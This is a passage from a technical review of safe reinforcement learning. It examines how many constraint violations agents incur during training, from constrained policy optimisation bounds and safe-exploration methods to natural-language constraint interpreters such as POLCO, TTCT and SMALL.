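Damping does not change the first four episodes of the two-route example, when the robot takes the shortcut every time because the penalty for lava is still low. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, measured how much this opening phase can matter. In their main test, a simulated drone with two propellers has to climb to one metre. Before each episode, a learning algorithm sees the drone's starting state and payload and picks one of six ready-made controllers. Fast controllers track the target well but overshoot it, and the budget allows an average overshoot of 1.75 cm.

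They compared their own method with two others that increase the weight on cost as past violations accumulate. In both, the weight starts at zero, so their policies exceed the budget before the weight is large enough to correct them. These two methods took about 10,000 of the 200,000 episodes to settle, and more than half of their total violation occurred in that period. Exceeding the budget also made their early reward look good, since a policy can get more reward than the best permitted one only by going over budget.

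An alternative is to start with a high penalty. Achiam and colleagues tried this in 2017 with a primal-dual method on their two simplest simulated tasks, setting the initial penalty multiplier to 1,000. The agent kept to the constraint but could lose a lot of reward. They also argue that a high initial penalty may protect the agent only for a while. Once the penalty has fallen, the agent may learn a new skill that makes violations more rewarding, and the penalty then has to rise again. Something similar happened to a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. It kept roughly to the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its violations increased sharply.

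Pandit and colleagues' algorithm computes the weight afresh in every round, choosing the smallest one at which the estimated cost is within the budget. If the estimated cost jumps from above the budget to below it at some weight, the algorithm mixes the choices on either side of the jump. In the two-route example with known costs, the weight is 1 and the agent takes the shortcut one time in four from the first episode. In the drone test, the method settled within 1,000 episodes. Across that test and a second one on heating and cooling a building, its strong violation was 6 to 9 times lower than that of the other methods.

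It still depends on estimates. In further runs on the building, average discomfort initially went over budget while the algorithm was learning what each thermostat schedule cost. The problem is also much simpler than full reinforcement learning, because the algorithm chooses one controller per episode from a short list and doesn't have to learn a sequence of actions. Pandit and colleagues leave the extension to reinforcement learning for later work.

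### The per-update bound of Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization is the main reason to doubt that guarantees can apply only at the end of training. Achiam and colleagues presented it as the first general method of its kind to guarantee "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", including for neural network policies. It also computes its multipliers from scratch at every update, so the penalty for violations doesn't start at zero and isn't lowered by earlier cautious episodes.

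At each update, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the budget and whose average *KL divergence* from the current policy is at most δ. KL divergence measures how differently two policies spread their probability over actions, so this limit keeps the new policy close to the current one. To estimate a candidate's cost, the algorithm takes the current policy's cost and adds the extra cost of the actions that the candidate would choose differently.

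The estimate uses data from the states that the current policy visits. A new policy will reach somewhat different states, and the robot may find more lava there. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

J_C(new π) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, that can result from choosing an action with the new policy instead of the current one. Unlike the bounds on weak violation, this bound applies to each update separately, so a later policy whose cost is below the limit can't offset an earlier one that exceeded it.

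This approach works well for the two routes. The robot makes only one decision, so changing the policy can't lead it to make that decision in an unfamiliar state. If the robot starts on the detour and knows both costs, the algorithm raises the probability of the shortcut in small steps until it reaches 1/4 and then stops, so strong violation is zero. Each of the conditions that make this possible is harder to meet in harder problems.

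When the current policy meets the budget, the search for an update has at least one solution, because keeping that policy is always permitted. An untrained robot that picks between the two routes at random has an expected cost of 2, and there may be no policy close to it with a cost of 1 or less. If there is none, the algorithm switches to an update that only reduces cost, which the bound above does not cover. The robot stays over budget until enough of these updates have brought the cost down. Even if training starts within the budget, a later update may begin from a policy that is over it, because the bound allows the next policy to exceed the budget.

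Achiam and colleagues limited the size of each update with δ = 0.01 and used γ = 0.995 in their experiments. The permitted excess is then about 5,600 × ε, while the budgets in the same experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10. If each step costs at most 1, the highest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − γ) = 200, for a robot that stands on lava forever. The bound is therefore uninformative once ε exceeds roughly 0.036, because it permits more cost than any policy could produce. With γ = 0.9 the factor would be about 13 instead of 5,600, but the agent would give little weight to anything more than a few dozen steps ahead.

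Smaller updates tighten the bound only slowly because the excess depends on the square root of δ. Reducing the excess a hundredfold takes a δ ten thousand times smaller. Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter update that would keep every policy within the budget if the first one is. They rejected it for practical use because its steps would be too small, and people run the looser approximation instead.

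The bound assumes that the current policy's cost and the effect of each action on cost are known. The algorithm instead estimates both from a batch of experience, and it replaces the exact search with a simpler approximate one. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that these errors can produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit. In their more complex tasks, one setting for the cost estimates made the algorithm substantially overestimate how much cost responds to a change in the policy, which led it to take unsafe steps. As a safety factor, they added the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the agent's cost, which made up for almost all of the approximation error in their tests.

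In their experiments, the method did better than the size of the bound would suggest. On the simpler tasks, its cost followed the limit almost exactly, while the primal-dual method they compared it with often went too far above or below. Later tests have been less favourable, including the Safety Gym benchmark described earlier. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) used the same algorithm to try to keep the probability of exceeding a cost limit at or below 2% on three simulated tasks. The probability averaged 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1% over the second half of training and 30 runs per task.

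That test was demanding because the algorithm received a cost signal only in the few episodes that exceeded the limit, which makes the probability hard to estimate. The test is still relevant to a rule such as "do not step on lava" once violations have become rare. Tangri and Calliess extend the per-update bound to their own algorithm and state that both versions of the bound leave out estimation error. Larger batches would reduce that error, but the robot collects each batch by following its current policy, so any steps on lava happen before the algorithm can learn from them.

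## Why learning without violations requires knowledge in advance

The algorithms described so far find out whether an action breaks the rule by taking it. Quicker penalties and better estimates can reduce the number of violations, but they can't guarantee zero if the agent starts with no information about which actions do.

### Two worlds that look the same

A robot stands in front of an orange square. A key worth 3 points lies on the far side, and the only other object within reach is a ball worth 1 point, at the end of a detour. Stepping on the square breaks the rule in world A but is harmless in world B. The robot has never stepped on an orange square, and nobody has told it anything about them.

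1. Until the robot steps on the square, it observes exactly the same things in both worlds.
2. Its choices depend only on its observations and on chance, so the probability p that it ever steps on the square is the same in both worlds.
3. In world A the step is a violation, so the robot breaks the rule with probability p.
4. In world B the robot has to cross the square to get the key, so with probability 1 − p it misses out on 2 points in every episode.

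To be certain of avoiding violations in world A, the robot must have p = 0, but it then loses 2,000 points over 1,000 episodes in world B. With p = 1, it gets the key in world B but breaks the rule in world A. A cleverer algorithm doesn't help, because it would still have to choose from identical observations. One violation may be an acceptable way to find out which world the robot is in, but a robot that meets fifty unfamiliar kinds of square may commit fifty violations.

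*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which a mistake is permanent. In one environment, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is zero forever. The other environment swaps the two actions. Any algorithm's losses grow in proportion to the length of the run in at least one of the two environments.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study an agent that is certain to approach, in the long run, the best reward still available to it in every environment with computable probabilities. They prove that unless the true environment offers nearly maximal reward forever, every event either happens eventually or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.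 Similarly, the agent either steps on lava eventually or permanently loses the ability to do so. Few practical agents have such a strong guarantee, so the theorem doesn't predict that a particular robot will step on lava.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the dilemma the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Theorists can avoid it by assuming that the agent can recover from every error, giving it knowledge in advance, or letting it ask for help. Assuming recovery makes violations tolerable but doesn't prevent them. Müller and colleagues' 2024 algorithm, for example, needs no prior knowledge of the environment, but its strong violation isn't zero.

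### A policy known to be safe

Suppose the robot knows that the detour is safe. This doesn't tell it which world it is in, but it can take the detour while it gathers data. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, turned this idea into a guarantee. Their agent starts with a *strictly safe* policy, meaning one whose expected cost c₀ is below the budget d, and it knows c₀. Before each episode, the agent

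1. estimates the reward, cost and effect of every action from past episodes;
2. adds an allowance for uncertainty to each estimated cost, where the optimistic algorithms described earlier subtract one;
3. finds the policies whose total cost stays within the budget even with these allowances;
4. runs the most promising of them, judged by an optimistic estimate of reward.

At first the allowances are so large that even the known policy fails the test, and the agent repeats that policy. Once the data is good enough for the known policy to pass with a margin, the agent can also approve policies close to it, such as one that takes the detour nearly always and crosses the square occasionally. Every policy in training has an expected cost within the budget, and strong violation is therefore zero, with a probability that the designer can set arbitrarily close to 1. The total reward lost over K episodes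 grows roughly as √K.

Learning can start very slowly. Suppose a task has ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, a known policy follows a fixed route, and the slack d − c₀ is 1. With a permitted failure probability of 1%, the agent stays on that route for about the first 150 million episodes of a billion-episode run, by the paper's formulas.

Liu and colleagues have a weaker result for an agent that is given only the fact that a strictly safe policy exists and the cost of that policy. The agent uses a primal-dual method and targets a cost below the budget, by a margin that shrinks over time. Its weak violation stays under a constant however long training lasts, but it goes over budget in early episodes.

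Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study a method that doesn't have to wait for the known policy to pass a test. Before each episode, the agent computes an upper bound w on the cost of an untested policy. If w is above the budget, it runs the known safe policy for the whole episode with probability

q = (w − d) / (w − c₀)

and the untested one otherwise. The expected cost is then at most q × c₀ + (1 − q) × w, which equals d. The untested policy can therefore run before anyone knows whether it meets the constraint by itself.

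For the orange square, suppose the budget is 0.01, the cost of the detour is 0 and the upper bound on the cost of crossing is 1. Then q = 0.99, and the robot crosses in about one episode out of a hundred. In world A, it has about a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once in the first hundred episodes. This still counts as zero violation under the theorem's definition, because the expected cost per episode never exceeds the budget of 0.01.

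Known safe policies therefore avoid the two-worlds argument only when the budget allows a small risk of violation. If "do not step on lava" means a budget of zero, no policy has a cost below the budget, so neither guarantee applies. The formula then gives q = 1, and the robot takes the detour forever.

The loss of reward during learning also depends on how much slack the starting policy has. Zuo and Stradi's new algorithm first searches, within the budget, for a policy with more slack than the one it was given, then uses the new policy as its safe alternative. Zuo and Stradi prove that any algorithm that respects the constraint in every episode can lose reward of order √K/ρ + 1/(sρ), where s is the slack of the starting policy and ρ is the largest slack that any policy has. The second term is the loss due to limited initial knowledge. If ρ is 1, this term is a hundred times larger for a starting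 policy with a slack of 0.01 than for one with a slack of 1.

### Evidence from similar states

The robot could also learn about the orange square without stepping on it, if nearby squares carried some information about it. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built an algorithm called SafeOpt on this idea. It chooses repeatedly from a set of options, such as settings for a medical stimulator, and must never choose one whose safety value falls below a threshold h. It starts with at least one option known to be safe and a limit L on how fast the safety value can change with distance. SafeOpt approves a new option x′ if some approved option x satisfies

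lowest plausible value at x − L × distance between x and x′ ≥ h

Suppose the ground must stay below 60 degrees, and let the safety value be the number of degrees below that limit, with h = 0. If the robot measures 30 degrees, give or take 2, the lowest plausible safety value is 28. If temperature changes by at most 7 degrees per metre, everything within 4 metres is safe. The robot can move within that area, measure again and extend it. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never makes an unsafe choice and finds a nearly optimal option among those it can approve in this way. It may miss the best option overall. If cool ground lies beyond a wide hot strip, the robot can't extend the safe area across the strip, so it gives up any reward on the other side.

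The method works because the limit on change, L, rules out worlds in which the ground is cool up to one point and deadly just beyond it. Lava on a grid is that kind of world. Suppose the safety value is 1 on ordinary ground and 0 on lava, with a threshold of 0.5. The value can drop by 1 from one square to the next, so L must be at least 1 per square. From a safe square, the robot can then guarantee at most 1 − 1 = 0 for a neighbouring square, which is below the threshold, so it never approves a new square. It would need a signal that changes gradually, such as heat.

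SafeOpt also assumes that the agent can pick any approved option directly, whereas a robot has to travel to it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to Markov decision processes with an algorithm called SafeMDP. Before visiting a state, the agent checks that the state is safe and that there are safe routes there and back. The agent has to know in advance where each action leads.

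The more recent *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines smoothness with a known safe policy. It proves that, for continuous states and actions, the expected cost is within the budget in every episode with high probability. The theorem assumes known limits on how sharply costs and the effects of actions can change, and a fallback policy that meets the budget in every environment the agent considers plausible at the start. The detour would qualify as a fallback policy because it obeys the rule in both world A and world B.

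### Asking an adviser

An adviser who knows which world the agent is in can resolve the agent's uncertainty without a violation. Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an adviser and observe the result. The adviser must never take an action that ruins the agent's long-run prospects, and must take a best action with at least some small probability.

Suppose that probability is 0.1. The adviser then crosses the square at least one time in ten in world B and never in world A, so a single crossing proves that the square is harmless. If the robot initially thought both worlds equally likely and the adviser takes the detour 44 times in a row, the probability of world B drops below 1%. The robot can learn which world it is in without entering the square because the adviser already knew whether the square was harmless.

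Showing that the agent can eventually stop asking is harder. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that sees a new situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor. They prove that if the agent asks less often over time, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor would always avoid one. In the proof, situations fall into many small groups, and the agent learns nothing about one group from an answer about another. It never asks about most groups, so it has to guess how to act in them. Each wrong guess carries a small risk of catastrophe, and these risks accumulate.

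The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn and the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent then follows a policy learned from the mentor's past answers and occasionally asks at random. It also asks when it is about to take an action that the mentor has never chosen in a similar enough situation. As the run gets longer, the added risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which the agent asks both go to zero.

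The number of questions per round may fall toward zero slowly. If two numbers describe each situation, the bound on total questions over T rounds grows as T^0.9, and with ten numbers it grows as T^0.976. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 250,000 questions in a million rounds with two numbers, and about 720,000 with ten. These are worst-case bounds, so real situations might need fewer.

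The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to sequential tasks with irreversible errors and no resets. The agent's reward approaches the mentor's, which need not be the best possible. If the mentor needlessly avoids orange squares in world B, the agent can do the same and still satisfy the theorem.

### What a sentence supplies

A rule in words also gives the robot knowledge in advance. Kosoy points out that for any task a person can do, the necessary knowledge already exists, and the hard part is transferring it to the algorithm. A sentence is an easy way to transfer some of it. How much the sentence helps depends on why worlds A and B differ.

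| What the robot doesn't know | World A | World B | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | The square is lava, and the owner forbids lava | The square is lava, but the owner forbids only water | The sentence |
| The consequences of its actions | The ground before the lava is slippery, and the robot slides onto it | The ground has grip, and the robot stops in time | Knowledge of how the robot moves on that ground |
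| What lava looks like | The orange square is lava | The orange square is carpet | Examples or a description of lava |

A heatproof robot that can rust illustrates the first row. It recognises lava and water and knows where each move leads, but it can't work out from the grid which of the two its owner wants it to avoid. It learns this before it moves if the owner says "Do not step on lava". The robot receives this sentence in world A but not in world B, so the premise that the two worlds look the same no longer holds. In the other two rows, the owner gives the same sentence in both worlds, so the two-worlds argument still applies.

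A robot with an untrained policy may have the rule and detect lava perfectly, but it has not yet learned which of its four actions moves it to the right. The interpreter built by Yang and colleagues marks the forbidden squares in view, but the marks don't show which action leads to them. The robot can learn this safely on open ground by trying each action, provided that its moves work the same way next to the lava. If the ground there is slippery, what it learned elsewhere will be wrong.

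Turchetta and colleagues showed that an agent can follow a safety rule and still get stuck because it didn't plan ahead. They simulated a rover on 120 by 70 metres of real Martian terrain, with a steep hill and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rule was a limit on slope. One version respected the limit at every step but didn't check for a way back, and it soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Another version checked for return routes but ignored slopes, so it crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. SafeMDP, which checked both, stayed out of the crater and explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach.

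The test doesn't check the theorem's guarantee, because it covered one site, and the researchers tuned the model and used a less cautious confidence setting than the theorem requires. The difference between the rovers is still informative because they had the same terrain and slope limit. The stuck rover hadn't broken that limit, which applies to single steps and doesn't rule out dead ends. To avoid dead ends, a rover had to anticipate them from what it knew about where its moves led.

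In the opposite case, a robot plans its route flawlessly and can repeat "do not step on lava", but has never connected the word "lava" with orange squares. It can predict that moving right will put it on the orange square, and it will go there if the key is on the other side. An interpreter is supposed to make that connection, and if the interpreter is wrong, the robot acts as though it were in the other world. The interpreter also has to learn what lava looks like. Pictures, text or another robot's records can teach it without a new violation, but if the examples have to come from this robot, collecting them may mean stepping on lava.

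## What language-specified systems have shown about violations in training

Yang and colleagues trained their interpreter to recognize lava using data from a robot moving at random in HazardWorld. Researchers have since trained interpreters on text alone, on labelled trajectories and on demonstrations. After training, the agents in these studies usually break fewer rules than agents that ignore the rules, but the researchers report much less about how often the agents broke rules during training.

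### An interpreter trained on a random robot's mistakes

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the rules in HazardWorld. Yang and colleagues showed them a picture of the grid and a fact about it, for example that a friend could stand on lava at most five times, and the workers explained this to the friend in their own words. The collection has 984 rules for the grid and 2,381 for a simulated robot that moves continuously. Yang and colleagues used 787 of the grid rules for training and 197 for testing.

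The agent, POLCO (Policy Optimization with Language Constraints), learns in two stages:

1. A robot moves at random on maps that each come with a rule. The interpreter trains on the correct mask of forbidden squares for each view, which comes from the robot's violations and the true cost function, and on the correct budget.
2. The policy learns from the predicted cost alone. Its algorithm, projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO), improves the reward at each update and then moves the policy back to the set of policies whose estimated cost meets the budget.

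The policy also receives a running count of how far its predicted cost in the current episode exceeds the predicted budget. The stages are separate because, in the experiments, a policy trained alongside an unfinished interpreter adapted to wrong masks and budgets.

The random stage took up to a million steps, in 5,000 trajectories of up to 200 steps each. Policy learning took 25 million steps, in 2,500 updates of 10,000 steps each. The paper doesn't report how many of the random steps broke a rule, but the number was probably large, because a random-walk baseline had a high excess cost on the grid. If one random step in a hundred was a violation, the robot broke the rules up to 10,000 times before policy learning began. Averaged over both stages, those violations would add about 0.0004 to the cost rate.

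It isn't clear that the interpreter needed the violations. The correct mask labels every square in view, so a robot standing next to lava provides the same kind of example as one standing on it. In a simulator, where the contents of each square are known, a robot that stayed on plain ground might have collected enough examples. Outside a simulator, someone has to supply the labels. If damage to the robot is the only sign that a square was lava, the robot has to be damaged to get the label.

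One advantage of POLCO is that it can use one round of data collection for several tasks. In the main test, Yang and colleagues changed the key's value from 3 points to −3, used new maps and unseen rules, and trained the policy further without retraining the interpreter. POLCO earned up to 11 times as much reward as the baselines and had up to 1.8 times fewer violations. The hazards were unchanged, though, and a new kind would need new examples.

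The paper's abstract claims "minimal constraint violations during training", while a footnote leaves zero violations to future work. These are compatible because the goal is to keep expected cost within a budget, which ranges from 0 to 5 in HazardWorld.

The evidence about training is a set of curves in the appendix that plot cost minus budget. Unusually, they include the random stage, as the first 100 points. The caption states that POLCO meets the constraints throughout training, but this can hardly apply to the random stage. It is unclear which cost the curves show for the second stage, because the paper defines J_C by the true cost but, in describing policy learning, computes it from the interpreter's mask. If the curves show true cost, they are good evidence that the agent stayed within its budget on average while it learned. If they show predicted cost, they show only that PCPO controlled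 the predicted cost.

Later descriptions of POLCO omit its first stage, in which the interpreter needed true labels. Lou and colleagues write that the method did not require the true cost, and the 2026 paper on SMALL, a multi-agent system, describes POLCO's interpreter as learning without explicit supervision. Both descriptions are true only of its policy learning. A reader who relied on them would leave the random robot's violations out of the count.

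### An interpreter trained on sentences

Lou and colleagues' interpreter compares the rule with a written description of what the robot observes, so it can learn from sentences alone, without the random robot. They tuned its text encoder on 1,280 pairs of rules, in ten rounds of 128. The target similarity was 1 if both rules forbid the same thing and 0 otherwise. This tuning required no steps in the environment.

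Some of the work moved to people, who had to write the templates that turn observations into text. The similarity threshold also differed between tasks, at 0.4 on the grid and 0.55 for a simulated robot. Checking whether a threshold suits a new task requires examples of real violations, or at least descriptions of them.

Lou and colleagues trained policies with PPO-Lagrangian on the predicted cost and, for comparison, on the true cost, using four random seeds for each method and 20 rules per task. The two versions ended up about equally safe, and on some tasks the predicted cost led to fewer violations. Lou and colleagues suggest that the interpreter mistook some risky but permitted actions for violations, so the agent learned to avoid them too. If so, part of the improvement came from false alarms, and a more accurate interpreter might have produced a less safe agent.

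The hardest grid layout is full of lava except for one winding path. The agent broke its rule an average of 3.2 times per episode there, compared with 6.8 times when the researchers removed the language model that rewrites rules before the encoder processes them. Rewriting helped, but 3.2 is still high and probably understates the problem. The layout has no water or grass, so the agent can break only rules about lava. If the average covers all the rules and a third of them concerned lava, the agent stepped on forbidden lava an average of nearly ten times per episode with such a rule.

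Lou and colleagues also tested how much policy learning depends on the interpreter by replacing the pretrained encoder with a small recurrent network. Training went well when the agent received the true cost and the network only had to identify which rule applied, but it collapsed when the network also had to predict the cost. They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly whether the agent had broken the rule. GPT-3.5 produced the worst agent of all, and GPT-4 produced a better one that still performed worse than the full method. Both models are now several generations old, so the result is only of historical interest.

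An interpreter trained on sentences removes the violations in POLCO's first stage but not those in its second, because the policy still starts untrained and its Lagrange multiplier rises only after the interpreter has detected violations.

### Rules about a whole trajectory

The similarity method checks one observation at a time, which isn't enough for a rule such as "Do not cross lava more than five times." Dong and colleagues built TTCT (Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator) for such rules and wrote more than 200 of them. Some require arithmetic. In one, the agent starts with 20 health points, loses 3 on lava and 2 on grass, and must not die.

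The training data again came from a random policy. A program examined each trajectory and used templates to write rules that the trajectory had broken. The interpreter then learned to give a trajectory and a rule similar vectors if the trajectory broke the rule, and dissimilar ones otherwise. In every matching pair, the trajectory ends at the step that breaks the rule, so the method needs violations in its training data.

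In one sense these weren't violations, because the robot moved at random and had no rules to follow. The program wrote the rules afterwards, and a run with six lava crossings became an example for a limit of five. For a physical robot, this distinction would matter little, because lava would damage it with or without a rule. Recorded trajectories from another source could also supply the examples if they contained enough accidents.

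TTCT assigns a cost of 1 to the step that breaks the rule and smaller costs to earlier steps that bring a violation closer. Dong and colleagues trained policies with three constrained algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian; CPPO-PID, which adjusts the Lagrange multiplier with the controller from Stooke and colleagues; and FOCOPS, which computes an ideal policy update and then fits the network to it. An episode ended as soon as the agent broke its rule, so the average cost is the share of episodes with a violation.

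| Task and algorithm | True cost | TTCT, full version | TTCT without the smaller early costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

An unconstrained PPO agent broke its rule in 88% of episodes on the grid and 32% on the robot task. In all six comparisons, training with TTCT's predicted cost led to a safer agent than training with the true cost. The comparison favored the predicted cost, because the true cost arrived only at the moment of violation, while the full version of TTCT also assigned cost to earlier steps. Without those earlier costs, TTCT's average over the six comparisons was 0.40, close to the 0.44 for the true cost. With them, it was 0.24. A fairer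 test would have spread the true cost over earlier steps as well.

On the robot task, the learning curves show that CPPO-PID and FOCOPS agents violated their rules more often as training went on, even though they had the true cost, the equivalent of a perfect interpreter. They ended at 0.35 and 0.41, slightly above the unconstrained agent, although the spread between runs is too wide to be sure of the difference. Dong and colleagues blame the rarity of the cost signal, which makes it hard to learn which earlier actions led to a violation. A simpler reason may also be that agents meet more hazards as they learn to move. Yang and colleagues found that random forces hardly move the robot in HazardWorld's robot task, so it rarely hits anything.

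Ending the episode at the first violation makes the results harder to compare with those of other systems, because no episode can contain more than one. It also hides part of the difference between agents. For example, two agents might each train for a million steps, with episodes that last 20 steps if the agent breaks the rule and 200 if it doesn't. An agent that breaks the rule in half its episodes completes about 9,091 episodes and commits 4,545 violations. An agent that breaks it in a quarter of its episodes completes about 6,452 and commits 1,613. The first agent's share of episodes with a violation is twice the second's, but its total number of violations is 2.8 times as high.

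Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate violations, but they show that an interpreter trained on one grid can supply the cost on another. In the second grid, a wall of lava with a single gap separates the agent from its reward. Without further training of the interpreter, agents that learned from its costs there broke the rules about as rarely as agents given the true cost. As with POLCO, the violations in the interpreter's training data can therefore be useful more than once.

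### Several agents under one rule

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, which Wang, Fang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, extends Lou and colleagues' approach to teams of agents. The two papers share some authors and much of the design, including the similarity score. The new system, SMALL, adds a language model that outputs yes or no to indicate whether an agent has broken the rule. The predicted cost is the similarity score if the output is yes and 0 if it is no. The 2024 preprint used Llama3-8B for this step, while the published version uses the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

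The encoder learned from groups of three rules, two with similar meanings and one unrelated. As with Lou and colleagues' interpreter, training it did not require any agent to break a rule. The policies were trained with MAPPO or HAPPO, two multi-agent versions of PPO, using a Lagrange multiplier on the predicted cost. The simulator counted true violations only for evaluation.

The accompanying benchmark, LaMaSafe, has three environments, in which agents look for balls on a grid, steer simulated robots to targets, or drive on a motorway under rules from the UK Highway Code. On the motorway, five learning cars share the road with five others. Breaking a rule adds a cost of 1 and a collision adds a cost of 5, but the drive continues. Collisions between agents count as violations in all three environments, so whether one agent keeps the rule can depend on what another does.

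The paper gives exact figures for one task, in which two four-legged robots move to targets among a small number of hazards:

| | Reward | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO, no cost | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL with a random vector in place of the rule | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |

SMALL cut violations by about three quarters and lost little reward. The random-vector control shows that the agents benefited from the content of the rule, not just from an extra input. The figures come from three random seeds, and SMALL's cost varied by 4.2 around its average of 5.8, but the gap is too large for that variation to explain.

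HAPPO is an easier baseline than it looks, because it received the encoded rule as an input but no penalty for breaking it. Unlike Lou and colleagues and Dong and colleagues, Wang and colleagues didn't compare predicted with true cost. Their results therefore show that a predicted cost is better than none, but not how many of the remaining violations are due to the interpreter.

Wang and colleagues' tests of individual components are also hard to interpret. When they removed the language model that answers yes or no, the violation cost was 10.8. When they removed its answer from the cost formula, the cost was 4.8 and the reward fell to 5.1. The two changes sound nearly identical in the paper's description, yet the first produced careless agents and the second overcautious ones. They state that SMALL provides no formal guarantee and suggest combining it with a *shield*, a component that checks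 each proposed action and blocks or replaces those judged unsafe.

### Learning the rule from good and bad examples

In the 2025 paper *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, the agent infers the rule from safe and unsafe demonstrations instead of being given it, as is usual. In the experiment, an agent crosses a 5 by 5 grid where one room is dangerous at first and a second becomes dangerous after 100 rounds of training. The agent reads its position as text, such as "You are in room (1, 2)", but the experiment includes no rule in words, despite the paper's title. The learned constraint is a table, or in another version a small language model called DistilBERT, that gives the probability that a move breaks the rule.

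The table-based agent averaged 0.83 violations per episode before the change and 1.52 after it. An agent with a hand-written constraint, which the researchers updated at the change, averaged 1.10 before and 1.86 after. Even a correct constraint didn't keep that agent safe, probably because its learning algorithm was too weak to find a safe route. It reached the goal without entering danger in only about a fifth of its episodes.

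With DistilBERT, the learned constraint led to zero violations before and after the change, but the agent's success rate was 20%, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points over ten trials. An agent that always succeeded in two trials and never in the other eight would produce the same figures. An agent that stays near its starting point also has zero violations. The hand-written constraint with the same model had a 90% success rate and a violation rate below 0.1, which most users would prefer.

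The count of zero violations also excludes the negative demonstrations, each of which enters a dangerous room. When the second room became dangerous, the agent needed new demonstrations of entering it. A person could write such examples by hand, or a simulator could generate them, but examples of a hazard that nobody understands yet would have to come from real accidents.

### Can a picture give early warning?

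In all the systems above except SMALL and Lou and colleagues' method, the interpreter's training data contains violations. A pretrained model that can match images with descriptions of danger might not need them, and might even recognise a hazard before the agent reaches it. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) claims to do this with CLIP. Tetteh and Fleming compared each frame from a simulated race car with captions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" and added the average danger score to the update of the Lagrange multiplier. The update also included the true cost of collisions, so a collision that CLIP missed still counted.

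This was an explicit claim about violations during training. One version of the method also rewarded the car for frames that matched captions about safe driving, and gave this bonus less weight when CLIP's scores were ambiguous. This version's cost settled below the budget of 25 early in training, without an initial spike. It ended training with an average cost of 22.5 and a return of 31.8, while constrained agents without CLIP got almost no return.

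In September, Tetteh and Fleming examined the same kind of runs more closely and found no evidence of early warning. None of CLIP's scores rose in the 40 steps before a collision. The danger term changed the multiplier by less than 0.0004 in every run, so it can't have made training safer. Almost all of the return of 31.8 came from the bonus for safe-looking frames, and without that bonus the return was 0.06. In 1,000 test episodes, no car completed the first of the route's seven stages, and cost largely followed the distance travelled. A car that hardly moves can stay under its collision budget from early on, so the smooth cost curve isn't evidence of foresight.

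The results were also inconsistent in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with traffic. The June paper found an improvement at medium difficulty but none on the hard setting. In the September results, the share of final-policy episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4% on the hard setting, showed no clear change at medium difficulty, and rose from 14% to 32.7% on the easy setting. Repeated training with the same settings shifted these percentages by 7 to 8 points, so much of the disagreement may be due to chance.

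In a control on the hard setting, Tetteh and Fleming's October audit weighted the bonus by a constant instead of by CLIP's confidence. The agent was still safer than one without CLIP, and they detected no difference between it and the agent that used the real confidence values. For every system in this section, a lower violation rate is therefore not enough to show that the signal detects danger. A control like this one, or like the random vector in SMALL, is needed to find out what the agent learned from.

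### No total of true violations

A full count for one of these systems would have three parts:

total true violations = violations in the interpreter's training data + violations in policy training + violations in later training on new tasks

None of the papers reports this total, and none proves an upper limit on it. They provide the following parts:

| System | Violations in the interpreter's training data | Violations in policy training |
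|---|---|---|
| POLCO | Curve for the random stage, no count | Curve of cost minus budget, unclear whether true or predicted |
| Lou and colleagues' method | None needed | Curves of cost per episode |
| TTCT | One in every matching pair, no count | Curves, at most one violation per episode |
| SMALL | None needed | Averages for each method, no curves |
| Constraint from demonstrations | One or more in every negative demonstration, no count | Average rates before and after the change |
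| CLIP scores | None needed | Curves of true cost |

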